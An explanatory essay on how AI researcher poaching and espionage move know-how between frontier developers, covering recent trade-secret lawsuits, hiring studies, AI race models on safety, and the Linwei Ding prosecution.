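On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend. She wrote that asking about past projects and working out where Li would fit best were "routine" parts of hiring, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). If such questions counted as encouraging theft, an employer would risk liability whenever it asked a candidate about earlier work. The Next Web reported that Lin also found xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed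 anything confidential. OpenAI says Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. Li denies wrongdoing, and xAI's separate case against him was still active in June.

Lin was judging only what xAI alleged, so her ruling isn't evidence that nothing leaked. But it does mean a California developer can ask a rival's researchers about their work with little legal risk, as long as it doesn't ask for secrets or knowingly use them.

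If the case had continued, xAI would have needed to prove that OpenAI used the secrets. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an article from the employment law firm Beck Reed Riden, calls this one of the thorniest questions in such cases. Copied source code may contain lines that match the original, but a copied ratio of code to ordinary text in the training data affects billions of numbers inside the finished model, and nobody can identify which ones it changed. The rival could also have found the same ratio independently.

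### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has got further than xAI with its trade secret claims against OpenAI. Lowenstein Sandler's *Apple’s Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI’s Hardware Plans* rightly separates Apple's case, which concerns consumer hardware, from disputes over AI models. But the legal question of what a company may learn by hiring another company's employees is the same, and Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

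Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed on 10 July, names two of these people as defendants alongside OpenAI. Apple alleges that Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, kept a work laptop when he left in January and used a login bug to reach Apple's network folders. He allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while building hardware for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that he told a former colleague which secret material to study before her OpenAI interview and how to copy files without alerting Apple's security team.

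Apple alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's hardware chief, who worked at Apple for 24 years, used an internal codename to ask a job candidate about plans for an unannounced product, and told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". One candidate replied that he hadn't known employees could take parts from the office.

Apple also alleges that OpenAI and its partners got one of Apple's suppliers to carry out a secret metal-finishing technique by letting the supplier believe that Apple had agreed. If this is true, OpenAI took a secret process, not just the skill at judging metal finishes that a designer can lawfully bring to a new job.

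In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI denies the allegations and says Apple is treating ordinary job interviews as theft. A similar argument succeeded against xAI, but Apple's complaint describes what OpenAI's own managers allegedly did and told candidates to do. Lin had found no such allegations in xAI's complaint.

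Judge Edward Davila seemed to think so too. At a hearing on 14 October, he said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI's former Apple staff from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less keen on a forensic search of every device that held Apple's secrets, calling it a "huge ask". Apple's lawyer answered that the company would limit the search to a few people.

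OpenAI then pledged not to use the information that Apple claims as trade secrets. On 27 November it countersued (Gulf News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*) and dropped its attempt to have the case dismissed. OpenAI alleges that a man who left Apple to join it, and returned to Apple after six months, sent himself dozens of documents about a prototype and then presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff. When OpenAI first made the accusation in October, Apple said it had found no supporting evidence.

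In its countersuit, OpenAI also says that Apple encourages staff to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts, and so can accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*). It also challenges a contract clause that stops former Apple employees at OpenAI from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. The trial is set to start on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI’s ongoing legal battle*).

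That is a year after Apple sued, but hardware takes years to design, so a verdict in 2027 may still matter to both companies. In a dispute over a training method, a lead of a few months would be gone long before trial. An early injunction would help more, but only if the old employer has evidence. Much of Apple's came from server logs and from messages that Liu allegedly left on a colleague's work laptop. A researcher who remembers which experiments worked can use that knowledge without logging in to anything, so there may be no such evidence.

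### What studies of hiring have found

Economists and management scholars have tried to measure how much knowledge moves with employees. The classic studies follow inventors through patents. A patent lists its inventors and cites earlier patents, so a scholar can see when an engineer changes company and whether the new employer then builds on the old one's inventions. Almeida and Kogut applied this method to the semiconductor industry in 1999 and found that engineers who changed jobs helped spread knowledge within a region, especially in Silicon Valley.

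In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu used patents to follow engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when the new employer was less committed to its existing technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the employer's own, and when the engineer worked outside the employer's core field. If the same holds in AI, a late entrant should learn more from hiring a frontier researcher than another frontier developer would, because the frontier developer would already have most of that knowledge. But patents only cover inventions that companies choose to publish, and AI developers mostly keep their training recipes secret.

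Later work uses job records instead. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, took more than 460 million records from 2010 to 2023 and mapped the movement of AI workers among over 16,000 American companies. They then asked whether a company produced more when the companies it hired from had invested heavily in AI. In simplified form, their model is

Y = A × K^a × L^b × S^c

where Y is a company's output, K its capital, L its labour and A its general efficiency. S stands for the AI investments of the companies from which it hires AI workers. The exponent c measures the spillover. If c were 0.02, to take an invented value, a company that doubled S would produce about 1.4% more with the same capital and labour.

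Successful companies may find it easier to recruit from the best places, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used outside changes in who could move, including differences between states in how strictly they enforce non-compete agreements, and the effect remained. After adjusting for the number of workers, they found that the gain from AI hiring was two to three times that from hiring other information technology (IT) staff. They also summarise an earlier study by Tambe and Hitt, which put the gain from experienced IT recruits at 20 to 30% of what the original employers earned on their own IT investments.

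Companies gained when they hired from organisations that had few layers of management and often ran quick experiments, but gained little from hiring elsewhere. Wang and colleagues think that such organisations produce generalists, who have seen more of the work and can therefore bring more knowledge of it to a new employer.

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to study the network of AI workers' moves between companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It found that AI hiring had become more concentrated, with the top tenth of companies receiving 55.8% of AI recruits in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022.

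They also scored each company with PageRank, a measure that is high when many workers arrive from companies that also attract many workers. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher were worth about 2.3% more the following year, after they controlled for the size of the AI workforce, assets and other features. Investors and job-seekers may both be drawn to companies with good prospects, so the knowledge that recruits bring may not explain the whole difference.

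Both datasets give little direct evidence about frontier developers. Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies in the 2022 network, which shows how broad a category "AI worker" was. Both datasets stop before the bidding wars of 2025, and neither can show what recruits told their new colleagues. A spillover that makes a retailer 1% more productive also differs from a training method that closes a four-month lead.

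Li and colleagues found that in the United States, 27% of the companies in the top tenth for attracting AI talent fell out of it in an average year, compared with under 10% in the network of other workers. Ranking that high one year was therefore a fairly weak guarantee of doing so the next.

### Recipes that moved between Chinese developers

News reports about individual researchers changing jobs deal more directly with frontier developers, but they are weaker evidence. An article on Wallstreetcn argues that companies competing for AI researchers are buying the methods those researchers know. It compares developers to restaurants. When a star cook leaves one, the recipe soon spreads, no restaurant stays ahead for long, and the food gets better everywhere.

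The article gives two main examples. Zhou Chang led the pretraining of Alibaba's multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text, before joining ByteDance in the second half of 2024 for a salary of around ten million yuan or more. The article credits the move with a quick breakthrough that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's successful video model. Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and is listed as an author on the technical report for its K3 model. According to an industry insider, Cheng worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, which was Zhipu's strength.

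In both cases a researcher who was good at something joined a new employer, which then did well at it. Learning by hiring would produce this pattern, but so would a decision by ByteDance to spend heavily on video and hire Zhou as part of the effort. Nothing in the article suggests that either researcher took documents, and much of what they contributed may have been skill that didn't depend on knowledge from their previous employers.

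ByteDance's choice of a leader for its model division is a third example. The previous head was an experienced engineer, but mostly in search, recommendation and advertising. In 2025 the company brought in Wu Yonghui, a former vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on Gemini. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had spent eight months persuading him. According to the article, this suggests that large-scale training needs people who have already done it.

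### Whether knowledge works without the team, the data and the compute

Sceptics reply that a training recipe is of little use outside the company that developed it. A recruit may know the ideal proportions of twelve data sources, three of which her new employer doesn't have. She may have relied on software that flagged faulty chips, or on a colleague who always knew why a training run had crashed. Meta's first year with its expensive recruits, and its middling early models, fit this view. So does the finding by Wang and colleagues that hiring from some kinds of company brings little benefit.

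The objection is strong for a company far from the frontier but weaker for one close to it. Frontier developers have large clusters and very large text datasets, and many of their researchers have worked together elsewhere. They can also hire the people they lack. According to the Wallstreetcn article, an insider at one large Chinese company said it was modelling itself on ByteDance's data organisation, recruiting post by post and offering to double people's pay. Such a company is trying to acquire the team as well as the recipe. Apple's one-year ban on recruiting former colleagues would make that harder, which may be why OpenAI wants a court to strike it down.

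Knowledge of failures needs the least support, because a recruit can use it without remembering any code or bringing her old team with her. Suppose there are five plausible ways to train a model, only one works, and each costs $20 million to test. A developer that tries them in random order until one succeeds will run three tests on average and spend $60 million. A recruit who knows which three fail cuts the average to one and a half tests, or $30 million. But her advice doesn't help a start-up that can't afford even one test.

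The knowledge a researcher brings to a new employer also goes out of date. If developer B is six months behind developer A and hires one of A's researchers, B can at best learn what A knew on the day she left. One hire can shorten A's lead, but A's remaining staff keep running experiments, so B would need to keep recruiting from A to learn their later results and keep the lead short.

### How many people should know a secret

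A developer can't stop its staff from leaving, but it can limit how many of them know its most valuable findings. Suppose that each employee has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, and that everyone who leaves passes on what they know. If n people know a secret, the chance that all of them stay for the year is 0.9^n, so the chance that it leaks is 1 − 0.9^n. If nobody has written the secret down well enough for others to use, the company loses it altogether when all n leave, which has a probability of 0.1^n.

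| People who know the secret | Chance that it escapes within a year | Chance that the company loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 30 | 96% | practically zero |

If ten people know the secret, it will more likely than not leave the company within a year. If only two know it, it will probably stay, but there is a 1% chance each year that nobody at the company will be able to use it any more. For a finding that cost $500 million in experiments, that is an expected loss of $5 million a year.

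The chance that knowledge escapes depends a good deal on the assumptions. When ten people hold it, the chance falls to 40% if only half of those who leave join a competitor and talk. It rises to 89% if a rival targets those ten and doubles their departure rate to 20%. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth for star researchers, since their knowledge is much of the reason to hire them.

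People also leave together. In an extreme case, a ten-person team might have a 10% chance of leaving as a group and otherwise stay complete. The secret would then leak only 10% of the time, but the company would lose it whenever it leaked. ByteDance keeps two similar teams in its most important areas, which is a sensible way to reduce the risk of loss. If both teams know the whole secret and leave independently of each other, the chance of losing it falls from 10% to 1%, though the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19%.

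A developer could also split a secret so that a rival needs both halves. If five of the ten people know one half of a recipe and the other five know the other half, the chance that both halves escape in a year is about 17%, compared with 65% when all ten know the whole recipe. The chance that the company loses either half because all five people who know it leave that year is only about 1 in 50,000.

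Splitting recipes can slow a developer's own research, and these numbers show almost no downside because they leave that out. A researcher who sees only the data half of a recipe can't tell when a change in the other half caused a puzzling result, and may spend weeks and a lot of compute investigating it. A developer that splits its recipes will also train fewer of the generalists whom Wang and colleagues found so useful to the companies that hire them. Its rivals would learn less from each person they recruited, but the developer would have fewer people who understood its whole model.

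## Whether competition for researchers makes the race faster or less safe

If three developers spend a year hiring from a shared pool of 300 researchers, they will still have 300 between them at the end, so competition for researchers doesn't obviously speed up the race. Better matches between researchers and employers and the know-how that recruits bring can add some progress, but researchers also lose months of work when they move.

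Competition may matter more by changing the work that developers give their researchers. Suppose 60 of the 300 work on safety, which includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, and 240 work on capability, meaning what the models can do. If worried employers move half the safety staff to capability, the capability teams grow by 12.5% without anyone joining the pool. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds this kind of shift in a mathematical model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more companies divide a fixed stock of resources in the model, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

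Poaching can also change how far apart developers are, how long a lead lasts and what rivals know about each other. Two models of the race suggest opposite effects on safety.

### Why a narrow lead can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses its safety effort, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

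How much a team will risk depends on enmity, e, which measures how much the team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with a gap of 0.2 between them and enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. That would give the second team roughly a 20% chance of a success worth 1. By staying behind, it gets a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader took any more care, overtaking would pay. The leader therefore settles on

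s = Δ/e

where Δ is the gap between the top two teams. Once Δ is as large as e, the leader can afford complete safety.

A researcher changing teams can alter the chance of disaster even though the size of the pool stays the same. If a researcher worth 0.05 of capability leaves the leader for the second team, the leader loses 0.05 and the rival gains 0.05, so the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If the leader can replace her at once but the rival still benefits from what she knows, the gap shrinks to 0.15 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If she moves from the second team to the leader instead, the gap grows to 0.3 and the chance falls to 40%.

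The number of teams matters too, and so does what they know. With e at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting safety would win the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. If teams know everyone's capability, two closely matched teams cut corners however strong they are. Extra teams usually add to the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues found that a larger field can be safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more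 than risk-taking, because a weak and reckless team then rarely wins.

In the model, capability matters more to who wins when its possible range is wider. When teams differ greatly in ability, dropping precautions seldom changes the winner. Halving the range, from 0–2 to 0–1, raises the risk of disaster for two fully informed teams from 42% to 67%. If progress is limited by talent, research teams may differ enough that skipping tests is a poor way to win, at least until poaching evens them out.

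A recruit also tells her new employer how far the old one has got. This can be harmful in this model, but that result depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that knowing a rival's capability made the race more dangerous only when small differences in performance nearly always decided the winner. With more luck, the benefit of learning that a rival was far away outweighed the danger of learning that it was close.

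The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the harm of not knowing how far along a rival is. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. AI research involves many failed experiments, so luck probably matters a good deal, but nobody has measured how much.

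### How leaks can reduce the reward for speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

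A developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer wipes out what all of them stand to gain. Safety knowledge builds up with time, so a slower developer has more of it when it reaches each new level of capability. Slowing down also means spending longer with each dangerous model, but in Gan's main case the extra knowledge outweighs the added risk.

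Write V for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing developer accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (how much less a payoff is worth if it comes a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. The other term is the prize it hopes to take from its rivals. If a common rule slows everyone equally, nobody gains on anyone else, and delay is worthwhile whenever V ≥ r.

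Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With these values, a racing developer will delay a month only if that cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points, 33 times the cut the developers would require under a common rule. Racing developers spend half their compute on research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

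The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that racing developers would spend half of their compute on research, which is another assumption. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it requires developers to cut research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to stopping. The developers' choice doesn't take into account income from customers during the wait. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the direction of the result is more robust than its size.

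If all developers publish every capability finding immediately, they slow to the same 69-month pace without any rule. Nobody can get ahead, so speed no longer wins the prize. Each developer's research also moves all the others forward, so each developer has to account for all of the danger its research adds.

Poaching spreads a developer's knowledge to its rivals, as publication does, but more slowly and less completely. In Gan's model, a developer with a 12-month head start over two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level. If the rivals could hire enough of its staff to get within three months, its chance would be about 39%. The head start would then add about 5 percentage points instead of 22. Gan did not model leaks of this kind, but did try halving κ, which also makes a head start less valuable. With κ halved, developers spent 8% of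 their compute on research, took 29 months and had a 49% chance of catastrophe.

Real leaks would probably slow developers less than this. A recruit takes her knowledge to the developer that hires her, not the whole industry, and her old employer has its findings to itself until she leaves. Gan notes that a delay before publication restores part of the reward for speed. A developer losing know-how may also respond by becoming more secretive instead of doing less research.

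Leaks can also speed up research directly, because a recruit can steer her new employer away from experiments that have already failed. In Gan's model, if all developers shared everything, they would offset this speedup by doing less research, since none of them would want to go faster than the coordinated pace. But while they are still racing, they have good reason to use the time saved to go faster.

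### Why the models disagree

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams start with a gap they can't change, and a team can overtake only by being less careful. Leaks narrow the gap, which makes teams more tempted to neglect safety. In Gan's model, developers start level, keep their safety effort fixed and choose how fast to go. Leaks make building a lead less worthwhile, so developers slow down.

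Frequent job moves between developers could make them more patient for most of a race but more reckless near its end. Suppose a new training method takes six months to reach competitors through hiring. If the race will last another five years, a developer that skips a month of tests to get ahead will probably lose its lead before gaining much from it. If the next model will decide the race in two months, the method will spread too late to matter, and earlier leaks will already have brought competitors close, so the developer might have more reason to skip tests.

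The outcome also depends on whether developers can react to one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more capable company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest.

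In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one worked example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to make it race, even though both companies would be better off if both slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide new models for a while before releasing them. The longer the delay, the bigger the head start a company can build before its competitor notices, and at some levels of risk a long delay makes restraint impossible. Researchers who change jobs could help, because a developer's former employees may be the first outsiders to know if it breaks an agreement to slow down. Information about a rival can lead two close teams to cut corners in a single contest, but it can also support an agreement when each team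 can respond to the other.

Leaks may weaken another kind of agreement, in which a leader shares some discoveries and a laggard promises in return not to pursue a dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that when the rewards for leading are high, such agreements prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. A laggard that can get the discoveries by hiring the leader's researchers has less reason to make the promise.

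### When the best researchers gather at one developer

A single developer might instead attract most of the best people. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 0.5, widening the gap from 0.2 to 0.5 would let the leader cut the chance of disaster from 60% to zero, because it could finish its tests and still win.

Concentration may also reduce the number of serious competitors. If a frontier team needs 100 of the 300 researchers, the pool can supply three developers, but only two if one of them hires 200. In Gan's model, two racing developers take about 28 months and have a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months and have an 81% chance. Gan gives each developer its own compute regardless of how many there are, so these figures don't show what happens when developers divide a fixed pool. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a fixed pool and also find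 that a race with fewer companies is safer. In their model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when there are few companies, but more dangerous when there are many.

Developers that lose their researchers may not give up, however. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models races between states. In the model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. A capable and very hostile laggard gambles on the technology while still behind, so the shared risk falls if it catches up. The most dangerous lead might therefore be long enough to make a competitor desperate but too short to make it quit. Dziuda, one of the economists behind the AGI model, told UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school, that companies also stay in because a catastrophe would hurt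 them whether or not they were still racing, so they may as well try to win.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

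Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often participants chose the unsafe option. Their odds of choosing it were roughly 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so, when the other factors in the analysis were at zero. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

The title makes the result about falling behind sound stronger than it is. The researchers looked for it only after finding nothing in their planned comparisons. In the fullest analysis, being ahead made people more careful if both players had just chosen the safe option. If a participant had just chosen the unsafe option while the opponent played safe, the estimate was that being ahead made them slightly less careful. The setbacks also hurt only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The evidence that people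 copy an opponent's risky choices is stronger. If developers behave in the same way, a trailing developer that skips its tests could make the leader less careful even when the leader is far ahead.

A company that falls behind may try to buy a team, as Meta did in 2025. A developer that expects competitors to hire away half of its top researchers within a year may use its lead before it disappears rather than spend it on longer tests.

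A long lead gives a developer time for caution, but its managers might not use it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses lets its competitor catch up. The leader pauses when safety research is close behind, but keeps racing when safety research is so far behind that waiting would give up too much of its lead.

### Moving safety researchers

Capability researchers change who is ahead, while safety researchers may change how much being careful slows a team down, for example by finding a test that takes two days instead of two weeks. Armstrong and colleagues assume that safety slows every team equally, but their model can easily be extended by keeping the gap at 0.2 and enmity at 0.5 and adding a method that reduces the slowdown from each unit of safety by a fifth.

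| Who has the cheaper method | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither team | 60% |
| The leader only | 33% |
| Both teams | 50% |
| The second team only | 67% |

If a safety researcher takes the method from the leader to the second team, and the leader keeps using it, the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 50%. The second team can then overtake the leader while giving up less safety, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. It is still better for both teams to have the method than for neither to.

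This odd result occurs because only the winner's precautions matter. In one version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the loser's precautions matter too, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests during the race. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can also begin at any developer. A safety method then does some good even if it goes to the weaker developer, because it makes that developer less likely to cause a disaster. I expect this is closer to the real situation, since several developers already run powerful models at the same time.

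Developers may use some of the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers had kept their old speed. But racing developers raised the share of compute they spent on research from 50% to 61%, so the chance fell only to 66% and about a quarter of the benefit was lost. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds a similar effect among states, where the extra risk-taking can sometimes outweigh the improvement.

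A developer has less reason to guard a safety method than a training recipe, because it also suffers if a competitor causes a disaster. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, recommends that developers exchange safety methods and reports of accidents and near-misses, but warns that fear of competition law may deter them. Hiring spreads the same knowledge without an agreement between companies, but it is wasteful because the old employer loses the researcher as well as exclusive use of her methods. Publishing a method can make it available to every developer while its inventor stays in her job.

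The two kinds of researcher also overlap. Someone who can train a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so hiring her for safety may also help a developer catch up with its competitors.

### What evidence could settle it

Neither model represents a labour market. Armstrong and colleagues assign each team's capability at random. In Gan's model, research depends on compute and there are no researchers. Applying either model to poaching requires guessing how much a job move changes a developer's capability, or how quickly it shortens a lead.

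Some of those guesses could be checked. If narrow leads encourage corner-cutting, developers should test their models for less time when a competitor has just come close, including by hiring their staff. If leaks reduce the reward for speed, developers that lose know-how quickly should put a smaller share of their compute into capability research. Employment records like those used by Li and colleagues can show who moved and when. Developers would have to disclose how long they test and how they divide their compute, and they have little reason to publish figures that make them look hasty.

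Departures are also weak evidence, because people often leave a company that is already in trouble. A shortage of money, for example, may cause a company both to lose researchers and to shorten its tests. Moves unrelated to a developer's progress, such as a researcher following a spouse to another city, would be better evidence, but there may be too few of them among a few hundred people.

One developer slowing down would not be enough to confirm Gan's account either. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its research to the coordinated level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Staff who signed a petition for slower development in July 2026 likewise said that no developer could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A test of the concentration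 case would need to track the competitors as well as the developer that hired the star researchers. If the leader tests for two months longer while two laggards each cut a month of tests, the average testing time doesn't change, but the models most likely to cause an accident get less testing.

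## Espionage when valuable knowledge is in people's heads

When a researcher leaves for a competitor, her old employer at least knows she has gone. Espionage can transfer the same knowledge without the developer noticing. The developer may then think it is six months ahead when it is only one month ahead, and plan its safety testing around the longer lead.

### What a thief gets from files, weights and people

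The files a spy could steal include design documents, source code and records of experiments. Someone who copies the records of forty failed training runs can avoid repeating those runs. But documents often leave out the reasons for a choice, and many describe software or chips that only the owner has. Stolen files also start to go out of date on the day of the theft.

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. A thief who copies them and has the chips to run the model can use it almost at once, without paying for the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of openly released ones, potentially without any of the safeguards. But no one learns how to build the next model just by having the weights.

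A researcher can answer questions, adapt a method to different chips and explain why an experiment failed. One who stays in her job and secretly reports to someone else can also keep supplying new results, and perhaps files and weights. The recipient still needs compute, data and a capable team, as it would if it had hired her openly, and may struggle to tell whether her information is right.

### Why scarce talent makes people better targets

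Suppose developer B's best model is as good as developer A's was six months ago, and B advances at half A's speed. The gap grows by half a month every month. Stolen documents might cut the gap to four months, and stolen weights would close it, but in both cases it would then grow again at the same rate as before.

If B instead recruits several of A's researchers, they might raise B's speed to three-quarters of A's. The gap is still six months at first, but it grows half as fast. After eight months B is better off than it would have been with the documents, and after two years it is better off than it would have been with the weights.

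In the compute-limited case, the same recruits would help B much less. If they raised B's speed only from 50% to 55% of A's, B would need more than three years to gain more from them than from the documents, and ten years to gain more than from the weights. The comparison depends on how long the race lasts and on what the stolen model can do, since a model that can carry out research would also raise B's speed.

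A small group is also easier to study. An intelligence service that spends $30 million a year on 300 researchers has $100,000 for each, enough to find out who has debts, a sick parent abroad or a grudge against a manager. With 30,000 people to cover, it would have $1,000 for each.

A foreign company that wants a researcher's know-how can often just offer her a job, as ByteDance did when it hired Wu Yonghui from Google DeepMind. Recruiting her secretly makes sense mainly when she refuses to move or is more useful where she is. A talent shortage makes researchers more valuable to recruit, but much of that recruiting need not involve spying.

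Pressure probably works better for getting files than for getting know-how. A blackmailer can check that an engineer photographed a document, but nobody can easily check whether he is holding back his best judgement about a training run. Deception may be more useful, because a fake recruiter or a paid "consulting" call can get a researcher to mention that a method failed.

### The case of Linwei Ding

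The best-known AI espionage prosecution, *United States v. Linwei Ding*, concerns copied files. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he pasted text and diagrams from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors said 105 of them contained trade secrets, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

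According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the secrets described the computing systems that Google uses to train and run large models. They covered its custom Tensor Processing Unit chips, its systems built from graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The department also says that around June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. By early 2023, while still working at Google, he was setting up his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and acting as its chief executive.

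Ding told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputing technology. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes an event in Beijing in November 2023, run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, where he pitched his company on stage. He also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, writing that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. While he was in China, a former intern swiped Ding's badge at Google's offices to make it look as if Ding was at work. Google found out about the presentation and cut off his network access, but he had already downloaded the files to his own computer.

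On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, one of trade secret theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secret. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled when he refused to dismiss the case that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

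Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and let the theft convictions stand (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding committed the thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 and later. Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and wrote in the ruling that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023 (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

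On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than one year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

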